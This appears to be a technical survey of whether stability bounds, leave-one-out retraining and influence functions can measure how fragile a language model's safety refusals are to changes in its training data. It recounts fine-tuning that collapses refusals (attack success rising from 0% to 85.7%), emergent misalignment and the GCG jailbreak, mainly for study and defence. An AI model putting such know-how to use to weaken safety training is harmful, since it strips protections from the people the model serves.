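# Stability Bounds, Influence Functions and Leave-One-Out Tests as Measures of Alignment Fragility

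## Three ways to ask what one training example does

A large language model learns nearly everything it does, including refusing dangerous requests, from examples. *Alignment fragility* is how much a model's safety-relevant behaviour changes when its training data changes slightly. Algorithmic stability bounds, leave-one-out retraining and influence functions are three formal tools for relating a trained model's behaviour to single training examples. All three come from statistics and learning theory and are older than today's language models, so they may not measure anything useful about refusals.

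Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the network trains on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. *Post-training* then shapes the base model, partly through supervised fine-tuning (more training, on a smaller set of chosen examples) and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches refusal. For instance, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, had GPT-4o write explicit refusals to about 10,000 harmful requests, then fine-tuned two open models on the pairs. A developer or customer often fine-tunes the model again later, on data such as radiology reports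 or customer emails, and this can severely weaken its refusals even when nothing in the new data is harmful.

### Training set, algorithm, measurement

The training set is $S = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without $z_i$. In fine-tuning, each example $z_i$ is an instruction paired with a response. The learning algorithm $A$ is everything else about the training run, including the architecture, the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Running $A$ on $S$ gives a trained model $A(S)$. A *measurement function* $m$ maps that model to one number, such as its refusal rate or the log-probability it assigns to a particular refusal. This section is about how $m(A(S))$ changes when $S$ changes.

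The contents of $S$ depend on the training stage under study. $S$ includes the refusal examples when the stage is safety training, but when it is a customer's later fine-tuning, $S$ is the customer's data. The refusal examples then affect the result only through $A$, which starts from the safety-trained weights.

$A(S)$ can differ between runs on the same data because the initial weights and data order are random. This variation is called *training noise*. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the trained model as a random draw and study how its whole distribution shifts when the data change. The simpler options are to average $m$ over many runs or to fix every source of randomness so that only the data can change the result.

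### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines to answer. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set to which the model gives an unsafe answer. For a set $H$ of harmful requests, Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge labels the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}],$$

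where the bracket counts 1 if true and 0 if false, and the judge is another language model.

ASR can differ from one minus the refusal rate on the same requests. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that responds to a request for fake news with a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. The model did not refuse, but a human reader may well find the answer harmless. For this reason, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports both an unsafe rate and a refusal rate. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instructs its refusal judge to ignore harm, so a harmful answer gets the full 100 points for answering if it addresses the question directly.

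Measured ASR depends heavily on the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses to eight commonly used judges. The responses came from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request. Measured ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while based on one human annotator's labels it was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The cutoff also matters. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes but 1.3% when only 5s did. So if ASR rises by three points after someone alters the training data, the rise means little unless the judge and the cutoff stayed the same.

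### The three quantities

*Uniform stability* is the worst case. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define it for a loss $\ell(A(S), z)$, a number that says how badly the trained model does on a test point $z$. An algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S^{\setminus i}), z)| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } S \text{ of size } n, \text{ every } i \text{ and every } z.$$

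The bound must hold for every dataset of size $n$, including ones nobody would collect, and $z$ need not resemble anything in the training data. The smallest $\beta$ that works therefore depends on the algorithm and $n$, not on the particular data at hand. Bousquet and Elisseeff assumed a deterministic algorithm. For randomised training, the definition in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) averages the loss over the algorithm's randomness before taking the difference.

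Some authors replace an example instead of removing it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares any two datasets of equal size that differ in one point. If removing an example changes the loss by at most $\beta$, then replacing one changes it by at most $2\beta$, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. Bousquet and Elisseeff also list weaker notions, such as *hypothesis stability*, which averages the change over randomly drawn datasets and test points. A bound on this average is easier to satisfy, but it permits rare examples with very large effects, which are the ones a safety team would want to know about.

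The *leave-one-out (LOO) effect* concerns one dataset and one example:

$$\Delta_i = m(A(S^{\setminus i})) - m(A(S)).$$

The leave-one-out test measures the effect of $z_i$ by retraining the model without it and taking the difference between the two results. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the other order, so signs differ between papers.) The test is exact apart from training noise, but it requires a separate training run for each example.

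The *influence function* replaces retraining with a derivative. An example is either in the training set or out of it, and nobody can differentiate with respect to a yes-or-no choice, so the trick is to give each example a weight that can vary continuously. Training usually minimises an average loss in which every example has weight $1/n$. Add a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ to $z_i$, write $A(S, \varepsilon)$ for the resulting model, and define

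$$I_i = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, m(A(S, \varepsilon))\right|_{\varepsilon = 0}.$$

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that removing $z_i$ is the same as setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Following the tangent line that far gives the estimate $\Delta_i \approx -I_i/n$. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the same approximation as a first-order Taylor expansion of the measurement in the vector of data weights. It stresses that the measurement has to respond smoothly to the weights, so that doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles the change in output.

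The stability constant is thus an upper bound on the size of every LOO effect, provided that $m$ is the loss on some test point or an average of such losses. The negative log-probability of a given refusal to a given harmful request is the ordinary language-model loss on that pair, so a stability constant for that loss would cover it. The influence function is an estimate of the LOO effect, not a bound on it, and can be too high or too low. A stability constant can be large even when every LOO effect in the dataset at hand is tiny, because its size may come from a different dataset.

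### A model small enough to do by hand

In a toy example, the training set has 100 labels. Ninety-nine are 1, each representing an example of refusing, and one is 0, representing an example of complying. The model is a single number, trained to minimise the average squared error on the labels. That number is their mean, 0.99.

Remove the 0 and retrain. The mean of the remaining 99 labels is 1.00, so the LOO effect is 0.01.

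To compute the influence estimate, we add extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the 0. The weighted mean becomes $0.99/(1+\varepsilon)$, whose derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $-0.99$. Multiplying by $-1/100$, the change in weight that removes the 0, gives 0.0099. This is 0.0001 less than the exact change of 0.01 because the estimate uses the tangent at $\varepsilon = 0$ instead of the curve itself.

For the stability constant, we use absolute error as the loss, so the loss on a test label changes by no more than the mean does. Deleting a label from any set of 100 moves the mean by the label's distance from the mean, divided by 99. That distance is greatest, at 0.99, when the label is the only one of its kind, as the 0 is here. The constant is therefore $0.99/99 = 0.01$, and this dataset attains it. The constant is still 0.01 for a dataset of fifty 1s and fifty 0s, where every deletion moves the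 mean by about 0.005, and for a dataset of a hundred 1s, where no deletion moves it at all.

So far the three quantities agree almost perfectly. Now suppose the model refuses only if the mean is at least 0.995, and the measurement is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it complies. The model complies when trained on all 100 labels but refuses if we delete the 0 label.

| Measurement | LOO effect of deleting the 0 | Influence estimate | Stability constant |
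|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| Refuses (1) or complies (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The influence estimate of zero is calculated correctly, because the derivative is taken at full weight, where small changes in the weight don't change the output. If the weight on the 0 is lowered gradually, the model keeps complying until just under half of that weight is left, then switches.

The stability constant fails in the opposite way, by being as large as possible. Kutin and Niyogi (2013) observe in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that a learning algorithm with a yes-or-no output can have a uniform stability constant below 1 only if it ignores its data and returns the same answer every time. This is because one can turn any dataset into any other by swapping examples one at a time, so if no single swap changes the answer, all datasets give the same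 answer.

Refusal rate and ASR are averages of yes-or-no outcomes like this one. On the 520 requests that Wan and colleagues used, one flipped answer moves ASR by about 0.19 percentage points, and a change that flips no answer leaves it the same, even if the model came close to flipping. (If the model picks its words at random, the probability of a refusal varies smoothly, but a count over a fixed set of answers still moves in steps.) Researchers who want a usable derivative therefore replace the behaviour with a differentiable quantity, called a *behavioural proxy*. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models abstain from questions they cannot answer reliably. Their proxy was the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 held-out queries, and they counted actual abstentions separately. Similarly, Bousquet and Elisseeff analyse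 the stability of classifiers that threshold a real-valued function by working with the real value.

In the toy model, the mean is the proxy. The influence estimate puts the mean at 0.9999 after the deletion, above the threshold of 0.995, which correctly implies a switch. That inference requires the threshold as well as the derivative, because a proxy score alone gives only the estimated change in the proxy and not how far the proxy was from the threshold.

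### Removing, adding and rewriting

A slight change to the training data can be any of three different things, and "fragility" can refer to each.

One way is to remove an example from safety training, or from post-training more broadly. The LOO effect measures the result directly, and data filtering is the practical version of such removal. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, and dropped the 20% rated most likely to degrade safety before fine-tuning on the rest. This removed about 188,000 examples at once, and even correct LOO effects for each of them would not by themselves give the joint effect.

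Another change is adding an example in later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues mean this change when they write about alignment fragility. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and in one case ASR rose from 0% to 85.7%. Small LOO effects within the fine-tuning set are not evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. If any 99 of those examples would have done the same damage as all 100, removing one would change almost nothing, so every example would have a LOO effect near zero even though the model's safety had collapsed.

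The third way is to change what an example teaches while leaving it in place. *Emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, provides an example. Reddy and colleagues recount that models fine-tuned to write insecure code that nobody had asked for went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, whereas insecure code framed as educational had no such effect. Luo and colleagues made such changes deliberately, keeping an instruction and rewriting its response. They caution that an influence score does not predict the result, because it estimates the effect of giving the *original* response more or less weight. Koh and Liang do estimate the effect of an edit, as the influence of the new version minus the influence of the old, scaled by $1/n$. This does not contradict Luo and colleagues, because the estimate requires the rewritten example.

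The 100 labels show how much the effects of these changes can differ. Deleting one of the 1s lowers the mean by about 0.0001, while rewriting it as a 0 lowers the mean by 0.01, roughly a hundred times as much. An example can therefore be among the most influential to rewrite even if deleting it has a negligible effect. The difference is larger still in the threshold version. Deleting the single 0 or rewriting it as a 1 makes the model refuse, but someone who could only add examples would need a hundred more 1s to bring the mean up to 0.995.

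## What stability theorems prove about trained models

In the 100-label model, we can find the stability constant by checking which deletion moves the mean furthest. We can't do this for a neural network, because uniform stability covers every dataset of size $n$ and each one would require its own training runs. The constant has to come from a proof instead, which requires assumptions about the loss and the training procedure. How much we can learn about refusals from stability theory therefore depends mostly on whether language models satisfy those assumptions.

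### From stability to generalization

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to bound the *generalization gap*, which is the difference between a model's average loss on new data from the same source and its average loss on its training set. A large gap means the model has fitted its training examples without learning much that carries over to new data.

The link to stability is short. Take a training example $z_i$ and a fresh example $z'$ from the same source, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. The loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$ and the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z'$ have the same expected value, since each is the loss of a model on an example it trained on. The expected gap is therefore

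$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z')\big],$$

which is just the effect of swapping one training example on the loss at one point. Uniform stability $\beta$ caps this at $2\beta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable if $\beta$ shrinks like $1/n$. They proved this for support vector machines, ridge regression and other methods that minimise training loss plus a penalty on complexity.

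A model can have a small generalization gap and still be unsafe. An algorithm that ignores its data has $\beta = 0$ and no gap, but the model it returns may comply with every harmful request. For alignment fragility, the relevant quantity is $\beta$ itself, which this theorem uses only to bound the gap. A proof that $\beta$ is small for the log-probability of a refusal would guarantee that no single training example an attacker could write would change that log-probability much.

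### Worst case and average case

Kutin and Niyogi objected early on that uniform stability is too restrictive and that several natural algorithms violate it. A common relaxation is *on-average stability*. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) defines it as the expected change in loss on the replacement example, where the dataset and the replacement are both drawn from the data distribution. This is enough to bound the generalization gap because the expression above is exactly such an expectation.

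Like hypothesis stability, on-average stability can hide rare examples with large effects. Suppose the labels in the toy model are independent and each is 1 with probability 99%. Replacing one label with a fresh draw moves the mean by 0.01 if the two labels differ and by 0 otherwise. They differ with probability $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 2%, so the average shift is about 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the worst case.

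Averaging also limits the bound to test points $z$ drawn from the training distribution, whereas uniform stability holds for every $z$. If the training data are customer emails, on-average stability bounds only the loss on customer emails.

Bounds based on averaged stability can also loosen quickly as the required confidence rises. London's *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives a generalization bound from an averaged condition, pointwise hypothesis stability. With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, a stability constant of 1/10,000 and ordinary random sampling of examples, the generalization gap is at most 0.17 with 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence the bound is 1.18, which is larger than any possible gap. London's bound from uniform stability loosens far more slowly, but it also requires stability to changes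 in the order of the examples.

### Two runs that differ in one example

Bousquet and Elisseeff's results for specific algorithms assume that training finds the exact minimum of its objective, which neural network training does not. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, instead analysed the training procedure step by step. Their subject is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly picks a training example, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and moves the weights $w$ a little way downhill:

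$$w_{t+1} = w_t - a_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_{i_t}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the step size. The loss is *$L$-Lipschitz* if its gradient is never longer than $L$, so moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. It is *$b$-smooth* if moving the weights by $d$ changes the gradient by at most $bd$, which limits how sharply the loss can curve.

The proof compares two training runs that have the same starting weights and random choices but use datasets that differ in one example. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps. It starts at zero and can change in only two ways.

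- With probability $1 - 1/n$, SGD picks an example that both datasets share. Both runs then step downhill on the same function from slightly different places, which multiplies the distance by at most some factor that depends on the curvature.
- With probability $1/n$, it picks the example on which the datasets differ. Each run moves by at most $a_t L$, so the distance grows by at most $2a_t L$.

If the loss is *convex* (bowl-shaped) and the step sizes are at most $2/b$, the factor is 1, so a step on a shared example never increases the distance between the runs. The expected distance grows by at most $2a_t L/n$ per step. Summing this growth over all $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$ to convert distance into loss gives the convex bound below, where $\beta$ now refers to replacing an example.

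| Loss | Step sizes | Factor for a shared example | Bound on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | $a_t \le 2/b$ | $1$ | $\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$ |
| Strongly convex (curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ in every direction) | constant $a \le 1/b$ | $1 - a\gamma$ | $\frac{2L^2}{\gamma n}$ |
| Non-convex, with values in $[0,1]$ | $a_t \le c/t$ | $1 + a_t b$ | $\frac{1 + 1/(bc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{bc+1}}\,T^{\frac{bc}{bc+1}}$ |

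The convex bound grows with the total length of the steps, hence the title of the paper. If the step size is a constant $a$ and training makes $k$ passes over the data, then $T = kn$ and the bound becomes $2L^2 a k$, in which $n$ no longer appears. With $L = 1$, $a = 0.01$ and three passes it is 0.06, whether there are a thousand examples or a million. In the strongly convex case, each shared example pulls the two runs back together, so old differences fade and the length of training drops out. (The theorem also confines the weights to a bounded region.)

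Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Stability of SGD* that the bounds in the first two rows can't be improved much. They constructed losses and pairs of datasets for which the runs separate at these rates, up to constant factors.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the third row applies. That result also depends on when SGD first uses the differing example. In a shuffled pass through the data, the example is equally likely to be at any position, so the chance that SGD uses it within the first $m$ steps is only $m/n$. Until then the two runs are identical. If the step sizes shrink like $c/t$, they are usually small by the time the runs start to separate.

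London points out that for a single pass the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(bc+1)}$, so its rate depends on the product $bc$. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, this gives 0.0002 for $bc = 0.1$, 0.01 for $bc = 1$ and 0.43 for $bc = 10$. London considers the bound adequate for generalization when $bc$ is small, but as $bc$ approaches 1 the guarantees become "suboptimal, or even vacuous". Keeping $bc$ at 0.1 means starting with a step size of $0.1/b$ and reducing it to a thousandth of that by the thousandth step. Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners often keep the step size constant instead.

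### A constant step size

A constant step size $a$ removes the protection that shrinking steps provide. Once the runs differ, each shared example can multiply the distance between them by up to $1 + ab$.

The size of $ab$ in practice depends on the *sharpness* of the training loss, which is its largest curvature at the current weights. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (Wang and Ma, 2022) cites a finding by Cohen and colleagues that sharpness hovers just above $2/a$ when gradient descent trains a deep network. Since $b$ must be at least as large as any curvature the run encounters, $ab$ is at least about 2 and the factor is at least about 3. Over 100 steps, the factor compounds to $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Even if the runs started one ten-billionth apart, the bound on their distance would pass 1 after 21 steps. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot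 change by more than 1, so the bound is correct but uninformative.

How far apart real training runs drift has to be measured, because the bound assumes a worst case that they may not reach. Near a given point, a training step multiplies a small distance along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $|1 - a\lambda|$. An upward curvature of $2/a$ gives $|1 - 2| = 1$, so the distance doesn't grow. A factor of 3 requires the loss to curve *downwards* just as sharply, at $-2/a$. The smoothness constant limits only the size of the curvature, not its sign, so the proof has to allow for the downward case at every step.

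For constant step sizes, Zhang and colleagues constructed a smooth non-convex loss and a pair of datasets for which $\beta$ grows exponentially with the number of steps. The loss is a quadratic that curves downwards in some direction, so a small difference along that direction grows at every step. A better bound therefore requires further assumptions about the loss or the data.

Wang and Ma go further and doubt that smoothness is a sensible assumption at all. Standard optimization theory requires steps shorter than $2/b$ to guarantee that each step lowers the loss, but networks train with sharpness above the corresponding limit of $2/a$. Taking smaller steps doesn't restore the guarantee, because the sharpness hovers above $2/a$ at any reasonable step size. Their own bound avoids the assumption by using the loss accumulated over all of training, and it requires only that the network's outputs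 stay bounded. It may be a better theory of generalization, but they derive it by controlling the size of the weights, so it contains no constant for the effect of one example and can't be used to measure fragility.

Developers also usually train language models with Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each weight's step separately, whereas the theorems in the table are about plain SGD.

### Bounds that depend on the starting point

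Fine-tuning looks more hopeful because it starts from a model that already works. Kuzborskij and Lampert proved on-average stability bounds that take this into account. Their convex bound has two terms, one proportional to the square root of the gap between the starting loss and the lowest achievable loss, and the other proportional to the gradient noise. In the extreme case, a model that starts with zero loss and has noiseless gradients makes no updates in expectation and is perfectly stable.

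For non-convex losses, they replaced the global constant $b$ with the average curvature at the starting weights plus a correction for the starting loss and the gradient noise. This sum can be far smaller than $b$. They suggest choosing among pretrained models by picking one with low loss and low curvature on the new data. Zhang and colleagues later tightened the bound for long runs.

The theorem requires extremely small steps, though. The step size must be at most $c/t$, where $c$ is at most $1/(4(2b\ln T)^2)$. For $b = 1$ and 10,000 steps, $c$ is at most 0.00074, and the step sizes add up to about 0.007, less than a hundredth of a single step of size $1/b$. The model is stable under these conditions because training barely changes it. A customer also usually fine-tunes a model because it does not yet do well on the customer's data, so the starting loss is unlikely to be close to the minimum.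 Since these are on-average bounds, they cover new examples of the customer's task but not harmful requests.

### A stability analysis of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people rate highly, and developers rely on it heavily for alignment. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, applied stability theory to it in January 2026. The data are $n$ prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$, the objective is

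$$f_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The whole expression is the *regularized reward*.

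Li and colleagues prove that swapping one of the $n$ training prompts changes the value of $f$ at any prompt by at most an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. This bound shrinks more slowly than the $1/n$ of classical stability, and a hundred times as many prompts make it only ten times smaller. They also prove that the trained policy's average regularized reward on new prompts comes within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

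In this setting, longer training makes the policy more stable, unlike in Hardt and colleagues' non-convex bound, because a small gradient implies that the policy is nearly optimal. However, to reach the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, the proof requires $n^2$ steps of full gradient ascent or $n^4$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps.

The assumptions are far from how developers train language models. The reward must be linear in a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, and training adjusts only the weights on those features, whereas in practice RLHF also changes the network that computes them. The analysis also assumes that the true reward is known, whereas developers typically learn a reward model from people's comparisons between responses. We would like to bound the effect of one careless or malicious comparison, but the analysis only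 covers replacing one prompt with another, with correct rewards for every response to both.

The assumption that matters most for safety is *feature coverage*. It requires the features seen in training to account for the features of every possible prompt and response, up to a remainder that shrinks like $1/n$. So the theorem doesn't apply if an attacker finds a kind of request unlike anything in the training prompts. The constant in the bound also grows when the training prompts only weakly cover some direction in feature space.

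Li and colleagues tested the rates only in simulations, with 24 and 32 dimensions. They warn that people who apply the guarantees in safety-critical domains without allowing for a misspecified reward could underestimate alignment errors.

### Why average reward doesn't bound a rare unsafe act

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to regularized reward, which can stay high while a model behaves very badly on rare requests.

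In this setting we can work out exactly how high. The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)}$ and rescaled. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$f_{\pi^*}(x) - f_\pi(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big),$$

so the shortfall in regularized reward is the divergence from the best policy. Say that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that $\pi^*$ answers harmful prompts unsafely 0.1% of the time. Now take a policy that answers *every* harmful prompt unsafely, choosing among the unsafe answers in the same proportions as $\pi^*$, and matches $\pi^*$ everywhere else. Its divergence on a harmful prompt is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. Averaged over all prompts, the shortfall is 0.0069. With 10,000 training prompts, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Even if all the constants in the theorem were as small as 1, a policy with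 an attack success rate of 100% would satisfy the guarantee.

The stability part of the theorem is more useful because it holds at each prompt separately. If the original policy is optimal on some harmful request, and swapping a training prompt changes $f$ there by at most 0.01, then the unsafe rate on that request can rise from 0.1% to at most about 0.8%. This bound is somewhat useful, although it allows an eightfold increase. If the original policy is not optimal, the argument fails. The new policy may earn less reward but stay closer to the reference model, so $f$ can remain the same while the unsafe rate changes a lot.

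### Differential privacy as stability by design

The bounds so far are used to prove that existing training methods are stable. With *differential privacy*, engineers instead change the training method to guarantee stability, typically by limiting the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update. It was originally designed to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Since the guarantee comes from the limit and the noise, it needs no assumption about convexity or smoothness, and it holds for large neural networks as well as linear models.

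A training method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the small weight in the definition of influence. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The same inequality holds for the chance of an unsafe answer to a fixed request and for the expected attack success rate.

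The differential privacy bound is multiplicative, unlike a uniform stability constant, so it suits rare events. Suppose a model answers a certain request unsafely with probability 0.1%. If uniform stability allows a change of 0.01, changing one training example could raise this probability to 1.1%. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one example could raise it to at most 0.27%.

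The factor compounds when more than one example changes. For $k$ examples it becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a rule that *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) takes from a textbook by Dwork and Roth. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and five changed examples, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, so the theorem guarantees only that the 0.1% unsafe rate stays below about 14.8%. With seven examples, the bound exceeds 100%. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows. If it is $10^{-5}$ for one example, it adds another 0.27 percentage points to the bound for five.

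Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ could protect a model's refusals only by making fine-tuning nearly useless, because differential privacy doesn't distinguish between harmful and useful behaviour. Guo and colleagues destroyed a model's refusals with 100 ordinary fine-tuning examples. To limit the combined effect of 100 examples to a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, we would need $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the model would then produce the customer's preferred style of answer 1% of the time after training on 100 unrelated examples, it could do so at most 2.7% of the time after training on the customer's 100.

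Private training also reduces accuracy at less extreme settings. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues, in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Better techniques may close part of such gaps, but Feldman argues that some of the loss is unavoidable.

### Rare cases and memorization

Feldman starts from the fact that real data have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs has many pictures of common species in ordinary poses and a few of almost everything else, so a training set of $n$ photographs will contain many kinds of bird exactly once. From one example, a learner can't distinguish a kind that makes up around $1/n$ of all birds, which is worth getting right, from an outlier that will never appear again. It must learn the labels of both to get the rare but recurring kinds right.

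To make this precise, Feldman defines how far an algorithm *memorizes* the label $y_i$ of an example $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr[A(S) \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i] - \Pr[A(S^{\setminus i}) \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i].$$

Memorization of a label is, apart from the sign, the leave-one-out effect of an example on the probability that the model predicts that example's label correctly. A label counts as memorized if the model is likely to predict it after training on the example, but unlikely to after training on only the rest of the data. If changing one training example never changes the probability of any prediction by more than $\gamma$, the algorithm can't memorize any label by more than $\gamma$.

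Feldman's main theorem shows that each singleton the model fails to fit increases its error on new data by the expected frequency of a kind of input that has appeared exactly once in the training data. In one example, there are 50,000 kinds of input, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on), and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples. Each unfitted singleton then adds about $0.47/n$ to the error. Singletons make up about 17% of the sample, so an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

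An algorithm that always fits its training data perfectly cannot be uniformly stable. If the label on one training example changes, the model's prediction for that example changes to match. The stability constant is therefore as large as it can be, even if almost every other prediction stays the same.

Feldman and Zhang later found supporting evidence in image classifiers. Removing memorized examples reduced accuracy significantly, and removing certain training images mainly hurt the model on one similar-looking test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extends the empirical tests to language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorization. However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

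It's also unclear how far these results apply to refusals. Feldman's argument depends on labels that the model can't predict from the other examples. Safety training has in effect only two labels, refuse and comply, and a model that has learned to refuse requests for one poison will probably refuse requests for most others without needing to memorize them.

But some dangerous requests don't look dangerous. Suppose 10,000 refusal examples include one about an innocuous-sounding laboratory procedure, and a model trained on only the other 9,999 would explain it. If the model learns from that one example, deleting it switches the model from refusing to complying, which is the largest possible leave-one-out effect on that request. If the model doesn't learn from it, the model complies either way and the effect is zero. A metric that rewards low sensitivity would rate the second model higher. Feldman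 makes a similar point about theory, arguing that someone who used leave-one-out stability to decide how many labels a model should memorize would end up fitting none of the singletons.

A developer who wants both the refusal and low sensitivity to any single example can write more examples of the same kind. If the training data contains twenty refusals about that procedure, removing any one of them probably won't stop the model from refusing.

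## What retraining without one example shows

A leave-one-out test gives the most direct evidence we can get of how one example affects the trained model. Unlike the stability bounds, it requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss or the size of the training steps.

Training noise makes the effect of deleting one example hard to measure. Suppose the refusal rate varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2$, or about 2.8 points. If deleting the example lowers the average refusal rate by 0.05 points, the noise in a single comparison is more than fifty times as large as the effect.

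### Averaging over hundreds of seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran leave-one-out tests on a small network that predicts concrete strength from eight inputs. They deleted single training examples and retrained many times, each time with a new *seed* (the number that fixes a run's random choices). They compared the models' outputs on one test input with predictions from unrolled differentiation, a method that follows a small change in an example's weight through every step of training.

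For individual runs, the correlation between the method's predictions and the actual outputs was close to zero. But the averages over many runs differed slightly depending on which example was deleted, and with hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual averages approached 0.9.

Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions cannot predict leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond that the test is "not broken, just noisy", and a short calculation supports them. Say that the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, while runs vary by 2 points. Even a perfect list of the true effects would correlate with single-run measurements at only

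$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.025.$$

Averaging 5,000 runs per example would raise this to 0.87. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence against a prediction method unless we know how noisy the retraining was.

### 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small

The concrete network trains in only 580 steps, so retraining it hundreds of times takes little compute. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a language model in *LoRIF* to check their method's influence scores. They took 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and picked 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50 chosen sequences, for a total of $50 \times 51 = 2{,}550$ runs.

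They *paired* the runs to reduce noise. Within a seed, every run had the same starting weights, data order and division into batches of eight. To delete a sequence, they removed it from its batch, leaving seven, and kept all other batches the same. Over three passes through the data, a run without the sequence therefore differed from the full run in the data of only 3 of 384 batches. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic algorithms.

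Li, Le and colleagues measured the loss on each of 487 held-out blocks of text. For each block, they averaged the effect of each deletion over the 50 seeds, then compared the ranking of the 50 deletions by average effect with their ranking by influence score. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method.

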